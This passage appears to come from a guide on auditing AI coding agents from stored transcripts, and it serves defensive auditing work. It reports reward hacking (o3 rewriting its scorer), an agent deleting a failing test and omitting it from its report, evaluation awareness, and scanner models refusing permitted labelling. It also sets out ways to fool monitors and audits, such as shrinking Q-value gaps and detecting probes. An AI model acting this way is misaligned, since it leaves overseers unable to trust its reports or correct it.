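For comparison, people reviewed 1,014 runs and confirmed that they were clean. Another 8,229 runs are presumed clean, but METR left them out of its tests because it expects about 6 percent of them to be mislabeled. On those runs, a perfect scanner would appear to have a false-positive rate of about 6 percent.

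The best scanners had an AUC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. The AUC is the chance that a scanner gives a random bad run a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. With the threshold set to flag 5 percent of clean runs, the best scanners caught 80 to 90 percent of the bad ones. They needed to see the agent's reasoning to detect sandbagging, because a deliberate mistake looks like an honest one. The reasoning made little difference for reward hacking, which is visible in the code.

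*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, October 2026) reran these tests with METR's prompt. The scanners were GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had tested, along with GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5 percent false-positive rate, the best scanners caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 percent of the sandbagging. In one case, OpenAI's o3 had rewritten the function that scored its work so that every submission would pass, and all the models recognized this as reward hacking.

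OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a summary of the rerun, gives 98 percent for GPT-5 on reward hacking. GPT-5 was also in the original study, so the improvement on METR's figures can't be due only to newer models. The number of cases is also small, so a scanner that catches 101 of 103 could have a true sensitivity anywhere from 93 to 99.8 percent.

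Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label any of the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they kept METR's wording to make the results comparable. An auditor should count a transcript that the scanner refuses to assess as unread, since the most alarming transcripts may be the most likely to provoke a refusal.

The sandbagging figure is less informative to an auditor than the reward hacking figure because it comes mainly from one older model acting on instructions, often in obvious ways. METR also warns that some sandbagging leaves no trace in a transcript. The 98 percent figure is a reasonable starting assumption about blatant test tampering by the coding agent until the auditor has measured the scanner on that agent's transcripts.

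### Why most of the flags can be false

Suppose a behavior occurs in 1 percent of the 100,000 episodes, and the auditor's scanner has 98 percent sensitivity and a 5 percent false-positive rate. The scanner catches 980 of the 1,000 real cases. It also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 clean episodes, so only about one flag in six is real. That share would be much higher for a common behavior and far lower for a rarer one.

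| Episodes with the behavior | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 (such as tampered tests) | 3,920 | 4,800 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 980 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 50 (such as copied passwords) | 49 | 4,998 | 1% |

Checking 5,930 flags at five minutes each would take 494 hours, more than three times the 150 hours the auditor has for everything. OpenTools reports a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches from the rerun. A scanner with the error rates above would produce that ratio if about 3.3 percent of episodes were bad.

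A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more real cases. For half the flags to be real, the false-positive rate has to fall to about 1 percent when prevalence is 1 percent, and to 0.05 percent for the 50 copied passwords. METR found that scanners still had much room for improvement where an auditor can accept very few false positives.

### Correcting the count

An auditor who wants only to estimate how common the behavior is doesn't have to check every flag. Let *p* be the true prevalence, *S* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate. The share of episodes that the scanner flags, *F*, consists of true flags and false ones:

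$$F = pS + (1-p)f$$

Solving for *p* gives the corrected prevalence:

$$p = \frac{F - f}{S - f}$$

In the example, the scanner flags 5.93 percent of episodes, so the estimate is (0.0593 − 0.05)/(0.98 − 0.05), or 1 percent, which matches the true rate.

The estimate depends most on *f*, the false-positive rate. If *f* is actually 4.5 percent, the same 5,930 flags give an estimated prevalence of (0.0593 − 0.045)/(0.98 − 0.045), or about 1.5 percent. At 5.5 percent, the estimate falls below 0.5 percent, and at 6 percent it is negative. An error in the sensitivity matters much less. If the scanner catches only 88 percent of real cases, the estimate rises from 1 to 1.1 percent.

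An error of half a percentage point in the false-positive rate shifts the estimate by about the same amount, however common the behavior is. For test tampering, that means an estimate of 4.5 percent instead of 4, which most auditors could accept. For behavior that occurs in 1 percent of episodes or fewer, the error can be as large as the true rate. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behavior is, though not for catching every case. Their conclusion about estimation is too optimistic for rare behavior unless the auditor knows the false-positive rate very precisely.

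Few auditors will label enough clean transcripts to measure precisely how often a scanner flags them by mistake. Measuring a rate of 5 percent to within half a point takes about 7,300 labeled clean transcripts. METR's 1,014 would only place it between roughly 4 and 6.5 percent. The rate can also change from one set of transcripts to another. A scanner that flags 5 percent of clean runs in MALT may flag 2 or 10 percent of the coding agent's clean episodes, depending on how often customers ask for changes to their tests.

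It is better to treat the flagged and unflagged episodes as two strata, as with the groups from clustering. Reading 150 random episodes from each gives a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points at 1 percent prevalence, compared with 0.6 for a simple random sample of 300. The estimate also no longer depends on error rates measured by someone else. But it still can't rule out many missed cases. In this example, all 150 sampled unflagged episodes would be clean 97 percent of the time, and as many as 1,860 missed cases could still remain among the unflagged episodes.

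Comparing two versions of the agent is easier, because much of the error cancels out:

$$p_1 - p_2 = \frac{F_1 - F_2}{S - f}$$

Suppose the replacement has also run 100,000 episodes, and the scanner flags 8.72 percent of the current version's and 7.79 percent of the replacement's. Dividing the 0.93-point difference by 0.93 gives a one-point drop in test tampering, such as from 4 to 3 percent, which random samples of 300 can't detect. A half-point error in *f* would hardly affect this result, as long as the scanner makes the same errors on both versions. If the replacement explains its edits more politely and the scanner flags fewer of them as a result, the drop may not be real, so the auditor should label some transcripts from each version.

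### Passing cases from cheap checks to costly ones

Companies that monitor their own agents handle false alarms by checking in stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a system for the company's internal agents. It starts with activation probes, small programs that look for warning signs in the numbers a model computes as it works. A model-based reviewer comes next, followed by an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

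An outside auditor with only stored transcripts can't use activation probes, which require access to the model's internals. But a small language model or a text search can screen the transcripts instead. Suppose this first check catches 95 percent of the 1,000 real cases and flags 10 percent of the clean episodes, and a better scanner then reads only the flagged episodes.

| | Real cases left | Clean episodes left |
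|---|---|---|
| Whole archive | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| After the cheap check (95% and 10%) | 950 | 9,900 |
| After the better scanner (98% and 5%) | 931 | 495 |

The expensive scanner reads only 11 percent of the archive, and 65 percent of the final flags are correct. A person could check all 1,426 flags in about 119 hours, at five minutes each.

The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful because both may flag the same legitimate change to a test. In the worst case, all 4,950 clean episodes that the better scanner would wrongly flag are among the 9,900 that the cheap check wrongly flagged, and the share of flags that are real drops back to 16 percent. The system also misses 69 real cases instead of 20, and no later stage can recover the 50 that the cheap check missed.

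OpenAI tests its system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to get past the monitors. Recorded incidents can show whether a monitor would catch problems the company already knows about. For the coding agent, the auditor should read a random sample of the episodes that the first check dismissed, since nobody would otherwise look at them again.

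AI News reported results for a monitor that OpenAI had built on the earlier GPT-5.4. In about five months, it reviewed tens of millions of internal coding trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none triggered the highest level. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 trajectories. A 5 percent false-positive rate would have produced at least half a million false alerts. A team can review 1,000 alerts, but we can't tell from that count how many real cases the monitor missed at so strict a setting, nor can we estimate it from the MALT results, which are for a 5 percent false-positive rate.

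### A timeline for the transcripts that people read

Someone still has to check the flags that remain, and checking a single transcript can take hours. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns a long run into a timeline. The tool, which is built on Inspect Scout, numbers the agent's outputs in order and shows what happened at each one. Some entries are facts that a program can copy from the record, such as when the agent launched a helper agent or how many tokens it used. Others are labels that a language model assigns from a list of activities the analyst defines beforehand. Each entry links back to its place in the transcript.

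They demonstrated the tool on one run in which an agent wrote a machine-learning research paper. The agent and the 79 helpers it launched generated about 13 million tokens, 89 percent of which came from the helpers. The timeline shows a long stretch of sorting out permissions and tools, then building and testing, and then a great deal of writing and self-review. The model labeled only two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis.

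Pilditch and colleagues are cautious about concluding that the agent had few ideas, because each output got only one label, so a hypothesis formed in passing during an experiment may not have been counted. The agent used about 22,000 tokens on devising solutions and 7.8 million on self-review, which also suggests it had few ideas, but that calculation relies on the same kind of labels.

The model labeled every output five times, and for 82 percent of outputs it chose the same research activity each time. This shows that the labels are repeatable but not that they are correct. A scanner that called every edit to a test file "tampering" would be perfectly consistent and often wrong. Pilditch and colleagues say that establishing validity would require comparing the labels with human ones, which they did not do.

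The tool also shows the limits of its information. In the same run, the researchers traced 922 cases in which one agent session read a file that another had written, but they could not determine the purpose in 558 of those cases. The labels on helper agents describe what the main agent asked for, which may differ from what the helpers did.

For the coding agent, a timeline might show three failed tests, an edit to a test file and a report of success. The auditor could read those parts of the transcript instead of all 400 messages. A timeline would work less well if every label looked routine and the misconduct was inside one command.

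### Writing a record once and checking it against many rules

Auditors rarely know all their questions at the start. After finding copied passwords, an auditor may want to know whether the agent ever emailed anyone the customer hadn't mentioned, and an ordinary scanner would have to read the whole archive again to answer that. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, tested a method that avoids this rereading. One model reads each trajectory once and writes a ledger, a factual account of what the agent did, without being given the rules that will be checked. Later, another model reads only the ledger and one rule, and returns a verdict with a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

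The summary that worked best is a chronological account of about 1,100 tokens that gives the recipients, amounts and files for each action. Nagarajan and colleagues tested it on 900 trajectories from three benchmarks, in which agents did office tasks, served airline and retail customers, and provided telephone support. In half of the 300 office trajectories, the agent also completed a hidden harmful task. The rules ranged from bans on a single action to rules that combine several facts, and a script determined the correct answers from the tool results.

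They grouped the rules into eight sets. A 12-billion-parameter model was significantly more accurate with ledgers than with full trajectories on four sets, and its accuracy did not differ significantly on the other four. For the office rules that combine facts, its AUC was 0.777 with ledgers and 0.706 with full trajectories, while a 31-billion-parameter model scored 0.713 with full trajectories. Most of the gain came from the rule against emailing people the user hadn't mentioned.

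That gain probably reflects the reading method more than the ledgers. When the smaller model listed the relevant actions before judging a full trajectory, its AUC rose to 0.772, against 0.780 with ledgers. The larger model, reading full trajectories, also did better on rules that required counting orders or adding up payments.

The saving in cost is more dependable. If writing a ledger takes *w* tokens, one check against the full trajectory takes *r* and one check against the ledger takes *l*, then the ledger is cheaper once the number of rules *k* satisfies

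$$k > \frac{w}{r-l}$$

For the office trajectories, *w* was about 31,900, *r* about 30,100 and *l* about 2,100, so the ledger saves tokens once there are at least two rules to check. Checking eight rules with ledgers took about a fifth as many tokens as rereading the transcripts for each rule. If the coding agent's transcripts average 100,000 tokens, writing ledgers for all of them means reading 10 billion tokens once. Checking each further rule would then take 210 million tokens if the ledgers are as short as these.

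But, as with Clio's descriptions, later checks can't recover what a ledger leaves out, so the auditor should compare some ledgers with the full transcripts. The ledgers failed when agents that operate a computer's screen produced long outputs, when a rule concerned a message's contents, and when the ledgers did not record who took an action. These gaps are serious for the coding agent because a copied password might be one line in a long terminal output. The auditor should run a text search of the original transcripts for passwords and use the ledgers for questions about what the agent did, to which files, and on whose instructions.

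### Can a model judge its own family?

The strongest available scanner may come from the company that built the agent, or even be the same model. Dubois and colleagues cite several studies in which models favored their own answers or those of similar models. METR's analysis agents judged the agents they were reading about too favorably, but METR had no comparison with another company's model to show whether this was because the models were related.

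Some evidence suggests that models don't favor agents from their own company. In the o3 case, the OpenAI models in Hall and Thompson's rerun condemned an OpenAI agent as readily as other companies' models did. AI News reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 monitor consistently did better than relying on employees to report problems with the company's agents. But o3 had stated its plan openly in its reasoning, and favoritism would matter more in borderline cases. The comparison with employees also leaves out any problems that both they and the monitor missed.

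Hall and Thompson have not answered the question but have begun to study it. The Transect run doesn't answer it because Claude Opus 4.7 was both the agent and the judge, so its five matching answers could all repeat the same charitable reading. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), a paper on whether models' answers follow from their stated reasoning, uses the same scanner model for every model it examines. This prevents differences between scanners from distorting the comparison, but a scanner that favors related models would still give them an advantage.

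An auditor can test for favoritism by having scanners from two companies read transcripts from both companies' agents. Suppose people have confirmed 100 cases of test tampering by company A's agent and 100 by company B's. A's scanner catches 80 of A's cases and 90 of B's, while B's scanner catches 88 of A's and 90 of B's. If A's agent is harder to catch, that can explain only 2 points of the 10-point gap in the results from A's scanner. The other 8 suggest that at least one scanner favors its own company's agent. With 100 cases from each agent, an 8-point difference could still be chance, so the test needs several hundred.

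Favoritism does limited damage when comparison with human labels reveals it, because the auditor can put the scanner's lower sensitivity for the favored company's agents into the formula for corrected prevalence. Misconduct that neither the scanner nor the human readers recognize is a greater danger because it never enters the labels. This is one reason to treat a monitor's ability to detect misconduct and its trustworthiness as separate claims for outside evaluators to test, as monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) do in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*. They note that monitors, often built from developers' own models, are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies.

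For the coding agent, the auditor could run the most accurate scanner on every episode, whoever built it, and a scanner from another company on a random 5,000. If the two scanners disagree on 200 of those, reading the disputed passages at five minutes each would take about 17 hours. A person would still need to check a few of the verdicts on which the scanners agree, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

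## How a developer or an agent can distort a summary

Most of the errors described so far have been unintentional, such as an unlucky sample or a scanner that flags the wrong transcripts. But the developer has an interest in the verdict, and some agents misreport what they do. The developer can distort a summary because it controls what reaches the auditor, including which episodes, which dates and often the rule for picking out important moments. The agent can distort it earlier, because it affects what happens in an episode and writes much of the transcript. Drawing episodes at random guards against a developer who would select flattering ones, but it doesn't help when an agent writes the same false report every time.

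### A selection rule the developer knows

Regulators in Japan searched Meta's public ad library for scam ads. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, ran the same searches, and deleted the ads that came up. The regulators then found fewer scam ads, although Meta had not started filtering scams systematically.

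Any fixed selection rule has this weakness once the developer knows it. Suppose the auditor always tests the agent in the same list of situations, *K*. If π is the agent's real policy and π_good is a well-behaved one, the developer can build

$$\pi'(s) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{good}}(s) & \text{if } s \in K \\ \pi(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The auditor sees only the situations in *K*, where π′ and π_good act identically, so their summaries are identical too. Outside *K*, the agent behaves as it did before, so good behavior in the selected situations doesn't rule out bad behavior elsewhere.

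Stored transcripts have the same problem. If the company knows that the auditor will read the 300 longest ones, and the agent tampered with tests in 12 of them, the company only has to doctor those 12. If the auditor will draw 300 at random from the whole archive, the company would have to hide at least 3,983 of the 4,000 cases of tampering to have a 95 percent chance that the sample contains none.

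This works only if the company fixes the archive's contents before the auditor draws the sample. The company can do so by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from the files and changes if anyone alters a single character in them. The auditor then picks episodes using random numbers that neither side controls, such as the results of a public lottery.

A hash shows only that the files have not changed since the company published the hash. The company could have doctored them earlier, so it should publish a hash of each day's episodes that night. The auditor can also check the archive against customers' own records. If the company has doctored 3,983 transcripts and the auditor obtains customers' copies of 50 random episodes, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one copy will differ from the archive. With only 12 doctored transcripts, the chance would be 0.6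 percent. These checks don't help with episodes or dates that the company left out of the archive, so the auditor has to look for those by comparing the archive with a second record.

### Hiding a critical state without changing the agent's choice

Methods such as HIGHLIGHTS choose states by the gaps between their Q-values. A developer who supplies those values can remove a state from the summary without changing what the agent does there. Let *M* be the highest Q-value in state *s*, and replace every Q-value in that state with

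$$Q'(s,a) = M - \lambda\,\big(M - Q(s,a)\big), \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

For the best action, *M* − *Q* is zero, so its value stays at *M*. For any worse action, *M* − *Q* is positive, so its new value is still below *M*. An agent that always takes its highest-valued action therefore makes the same choice as before. But the gap between the best and worst actions is now

$$\max_a Q'(s,a) - \min_a Q'(s,a) = \lambda\,\Big(\max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)\Big)$$

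The developer can make λ small enough to push this score below any positive threshold, or below the lowest score that qualifies for the summary. Using the gap between the best action and the average or second-best one doesn't help, because λ shrinks those gaps by the same factor.

Take the coding agent's decision about the customer's database, where the worst of three actions would wipe the data, and set λ to 0.01.

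| Decision | Q-values | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the database, original values | 10, 9, −50 | 60 |
| Updating the database, gaps shrunk | 10, 9.99, 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Choosing a repair, original values | 10, 2, 1 | 9 |

The routine repair now ranks above the decision that could destroy a customer's data. The change can't be detected from the rest of the table, because the value of reaching the database decision is still 10. A developer could also enlarge the gaps in five harmless states until those states fill a five-clip summary. The proof does not cover agents that choose actions at random with probabilities based on their Q-values. Shrinking the gaps would make such an agent more likely to wipe the database.

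The auditor can expose the false values by rerunning the agent from the database decision and forcing the third action. The average result would be near −50 instead of 9.4. But random checks are unlikely to find a few altered states. If the developer changed 1 percent of states, 20 random checks would miss all of them 82 percent of the time. It is better to start with actions that are hard to reverse, since a developer hiding the most dangerous moments would have to alter the values for those actions. But that would miss reversible harm, such as a tampered test.

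### Explanations that are mostly true

Most of the theory of manipulated audits concerns programs that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, imagine a company that has to explain an unfair program to an auditor and offers a short list of rules that imitates it. They measure the list's fidelity, which is the share of cases where it agrees with the program, and its unfairness, which is the difference between two groups' rates of favorable decisions. Their method generates many rule lists, looking for low values of

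$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

where *K* is the number of rules, λ is now the penalty for each rule, and β sets how much the company cares about looking fair.

They tried this on a program that used US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The program's rates for men and women differed by 13 percentage points. The best rule list agreed with the program in 90.8 percent of cases, but its rates differed by only 5.8 points. An auditor who compared the list with the program's decisions would have found it mostly accurate. Similarly, a summary that called the coding agent's repairs honest would be mostly accurate while leaving out every case of tampering. The auditor should check such a summary on difficult cases, such as episodes with three failed tests, as well as on a random sample. Checking difficult cases helps only if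 the auditor can guess which ones they are.

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that misleading explanations can hold up for people they were not designed for, and can carry over to other programs. A slightly poorer fit on new people, which Aïvodji and colleagues saw with the rule lists, may therefore not be a reliable way to detect misleading explanations. The researchers expect detection to be difficult in practice.

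Explanations of single decisions are even easier to fake. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a company that lies about its reasons to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin color and blames their shoes. Even if the explanation must be true of the person and consistent with the decision, no single explanation can expose the lie, because the company can always invent an innocent rule that gives the same answer in that one case. Exactly half of all possible innocent rules would work, since each rule that turns this person away has an opposite that lets them in.

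To catch the bouncer, one needs two people who are alike in every legitimate respect but whom the bouncer treats differently. Le Merrer and Trédan estimated how hard such pairs are to find, using neural networks trained on German credit records. Changing four sensitive traits at once, including age and sex, changed the decision in 4.25 percent of cases. Changing only sex and marital status did so in 0.27 percent. They put the number of pairs needed for 99 percent confidence at 160 and 2,555 respectively. (The usual formula for random draws gives about 106 and 1,700.)

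An auditor with an archive of episodes can check a company's explanation without asking the company anything, by looking for pairs of episodes where the stated reason applies equally but the agent acted differently. If the company says that the agent edited a test because the test was out of date, the auditor can look for other episodes with equally outdated tests. If the agent repaired the code whenever the repair was short and edited the test whenever it was long, the company's explanation was wrong or incomplete. Finding no such pair would be weak evidence that the explanation is right.

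### Auditing a model that can change its answers

Publishing a hash protects only transcripts that already exist. When an auditor resends requests to the company's model to get new answers, the company could give the auditor better ones than it gives customers. It could also pass the audit and then replace the model.

Yan and Zhang's *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) introduced a guarantee against later replacement, called manipulation-proofness. Let *H* be the family of models the company might use, *h*\* the one it has, *S* the set of questions the auditor asks, and μ the property in question, such as unfairness. The audit's estimate μ̂ is manipulation-proof to within ε if

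$$|\mu(h) - \hat{\mu}| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } h \in H \text{ with } h(x) = h^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S$$

The company may then switch to any model in the family that would have given the same answers, and the estimate will still be about right. One version of the method in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) picks questions by searching for two models that fit every answer so far but differ in fairness, then choosing a question they would answer differently.

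This works well if the family of models is narrow. If every model in it edits the test whenever a repair is longer than some cutoff, answers just below and just above the cutoff show how the model behaves on all repairs. But a language model can give almost any answers to 300 questions and still behave in almost any way on the rest, so 300 answers rule out very little. Most of the theory also concerns equal treatment of groups. For less common measures, such as privacy, *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) calls manipulation-proof auditing an open problem.

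*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies auditors who already know some of the correct answers. It shows that this knowledge must not come from a public dataset, because the company could use the same dataset to prepare convincing replies. For the coding agent, the auditor could use requests for which customers have privately shared the agent's original replies.

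Godinot and colleagues combine this idea with a hidden sample. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of questions. The company answers all of them and commits to the answers with a cryptographic code. The auditor then retrieves a random subset through an encrypted exchange that hides from the company which answers it has handed over. The subset also contains a few questions whose true answers the auditor already knows.

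Hiding the sample forces the company to change more answers. In an ordinary audit of 400 people, split evenly between two groups, changing two answers hides a difference of one percentage point. Godinot and colleagues calculated what it would take to hide half of a program's unfairness when the agreed set was twice the size of the sample. For racial unfairness in a dataset on reoffending, the company would need to change 156 answers instead of 39. With 50 known answers, the chance of catching the company rose from 68 to 90 percent. For a hate-speech dataset in which the smaller group made up 8 percent of cases, the chance rose only from 1.5 to 2.8 percent.

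The company can still falsify answers across the whole agreed set, and passing the audit means little if that set doesn't resemble real use. Because language models answer differently each time, the company could also generate ten replies to every request and commit to the best one. To prevent this, the auditor would need to specify how the company generates the replies and have someone watch the process.

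### Why an agent's closing report cannot serve as its summary

Coding agents usually finish with a short account of what they did. Reading 100,000 of these accounts would take far less work than reading the transcripts, but the agent under audit wrote them all.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by Transluce, measured how often agents mislead people in real work. It covered about 8,600 coding sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents. The study looked for two behaviors. Overselling success means making overconfident, misleading or false statements about the work, such as declaring an unfinished task done. Monitor evasion means weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission.

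For each behavior, a language model turned a plain description and some annotated transcripts into a detailed rubric, which the researchers reviewed and rewrote where necessary. A model-based judge then applied the rubric to every session and recorded whether the behavior was present, whether the case was borderline, and whether it was severe. A case counted as severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as damage that would be hard to reverse or unreviewed code going straight into production.

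| Sessions | Severe overselling | Severe monitor evasion |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.8% of 4,788 | 1.9% of 4,990 |
| Transluce's own | 0.1% of 3,627 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

The headline figure of around 2 percent therefore describes only the public collection. Pooling the two collections would give about 1 percent for overselling, but that average would mostly reflect how many sessions came from each source. Zhang also warns against comparing models, because each one worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. Since the rates differ so much between the two collections, an auditor has good reason to measure the rate in each customer's episodes instead of relying on a published one. The rates also depend on a model used as a judge, and a false-positive rate of even half a percent would account for over a quarter of the overselling in SWE-chat. Zhang designed the procedure to avoid false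 positives in severe cases.

In one session, the agent had to convert a set of integration tests. It noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but it didn't mention the deletion in its closing report. There it listed the integration tests as converted, with a check mark, and gave the number converted in that file. Someone who read only the report would have had no reason to open the file.

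A closing report is weak evidence because honest and dishonest episodes tend to end the same way. Suppose the coding agent reports success in 99 percent of honest episodes and in 90 percent of those where it tampered with a test. Before reading the report, the auditor puts the chance of tampering at 4 percent. After reading that all went well, the auditor should put it at

$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.90}{0.04 \times 0.90 + 0.96 \times 0.99} \approx 3.6\%$$

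So 100,000 cheerful reports would tell the auditor almost nothing about tampering.

An agent's description of its own work can mislead even careful readers. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat. After skimming the runs that the automated grader had marked as cheating, peralice at first blamed the grader, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. On a closer look, peralice found that the numbers in the descriptions differed from those in the code by small amounts that mattered.

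The auditor should check the claims in the closing report against the changed files and a fresh run of the original tests. A program can compare the number of tests before and after every episode, which would have caught the deleted test. It would not catch a test that the agent kept but weakened, so someone still has to read a sample of the edits. False reports are worth counting separately, since customers rely on the agent's reports.

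### Agents that recognize a test

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built a program that behaved well only when someone was examining it. LIME and SHAP are two methods of explaining a decision by changing the input slightly and watching how the output responds. The altered inputs look unlike real ones, so a second program can learn to recognize them. Slack and colleagues used it to switch between a biased program *f* and a harmless one ψ:

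$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The biased program judged criminal defendants by race alone. In LIME's explanations of the combined program, an irrelevant feature replaced race as the main factor in every test case, although the program still decided every real case by race. The trick worked less well on SHAP. On the same data, race was no longer the main factor in 84 percent of cases, and the program reproduced 91 percent of the biased decisions. The trick requires a sample of real data and a reliable way to tell the probes from real cases, so it fails if the probes look real.

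An agent may learn to behave differently when it is being evaluated, even if nobody designed it to. In one of peralice's test environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs. After peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. These figures come from a single environment, and peralice, who did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative.

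Anthropic found signs in 43 percent of its audit transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). For three earlier models, the figure was between 32 and 36 percent. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

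Safety tests can make an agent look worse than it does in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one changed its results substantially, in opposite directions. This may also explain peralice's result, because the added line told the model what the benchmark measured.

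An auditor therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that real conduct is somewhat worse. Estimating rates from records of real use is safer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests.

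The auditor will still need some tests for situations the agent hasn't met, and these should start from customers' actual requests and files. The auditor can also run each test with and without a line stating the test's purpose. A large difference, like the one peralice found, means the test results are a poor guide to how the agent behaves in real use. A small difference is harder to interpret, because the agent may have recognized the test in both versions.

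### How far to trust written reasoning

Many of these findings come from the reasoning that models write before they act, which can reveal a motive that the actions alone would not. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read this reasoning do better in practical settings than monitors that see only actions. It also found that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor, and that leading models are generally, though not perfectly, monitorable.

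The advantage of reading a model's reasoning may not last. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little ability to shape their written reasoning on request, which made it harder for them to hide anything there. By November, OpenAI was less optimistic. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well a model can reason without writing anything down and how well it can control what it writes, treating both as warning signs. Better basic text prediction and some design changes improve the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase the second. OpenAI considers both signs imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

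The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion in December from its own pre-release tests of models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Written reasoning is therefore much better for establishing misconduct than for ruling it out. If the coding agent writes that it will weaken a test to make the failure disappear, and then does so, the auditor has strong evidence. If its reasoning describes an innocent correction, the auditor still has to check whether the test was wrong. The auditor can judge the edit by its effects without relying on the agent's account, but can't always tell a deliberate act from a mistake that way.

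### Independent summaries and protected records

Having several models summarize each episode offers less protection when they all read the agent's own account, because a convincing account can fool all of them. Suppose each of three summarizers overlooks a tampered test 30 percent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will overlook it in only 2.7 percent of cases. Now suppose that the agent's account of the edit is convincing enough to fool any reader in 20 percent of cases, and that each summarizer independently misses the tampering in 12.5 percent of the rest. Each one still overlooks 30 percent overall, but all three now miss the same tampered test in about 20 percent of cases. Adding more summarizers would barely reduce that rate.

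Giving each summarizer different evidence is better. One could read the whole transcript, while another, from a different company, reads only the customer's request, the commands, their results and the changed files. The second can't be persuaded by the agent's account because it never sees it. When the two disagree, a person should read the passage. The second summarizer will sometimes mistake a legitimate edit to a test for tampering, because the agent's messages may contain the only explanation of why the test was wrong. It also has no defense against false entries among the commands and results, which METR found in some of its transcripts.

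The log entries have to come from a system the agent can't change. The machine that runs the tests and the customer's version-control system can each write their own log, as long as the agent can't edit either one. Each entry can also include a hash of the one before it, so that deleting or altering an entry breaks the chain. If someone outside the company receives the latest hash every night, the company can't secretly rewrite the log either.

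Such a log covers only the systems that write to it. If an agent sends a password through a channel nobody records, the log will have no entry for it, and the chain of hashes will still look perfect. Someone with access to the company's systems has to check which channels exist. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose placing independent evaluators inside AI companies to test specific claims, the first of which is that monitors cover every setting where the company uses its agents internally. They have announced a first pilot with OpenAI. An evaluator who is present while the agents run can try an unusual channel and see whether the log records it, but an auditor who receives the archive months later cannot.

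## What coverage an auditor can guarantee

After reading 300 transcripts and scanning the other 99,700, the auditor could truthfully write that the audit covered all 100,000 episodes. A customer might conclude that the agent is safe to connect to a live database, even though the audit never tested this. "Coverage" can refer to past episodes, kinds of behavior, situations the agent could meet, or future use. The table gives the strongest statement an auditor could defend for each meaning, with figures for the coding agent.

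| Coverage of | Strongest defensible statement | What it assumes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | With 95 percent confidence, the behavior occurred in at most 1.25 percent of archived episodes | Random sampling from a fixed archive, and readers who notice 80 percent of cases | The full list of episodes, complete transcripts, and a second record to check for gaps |
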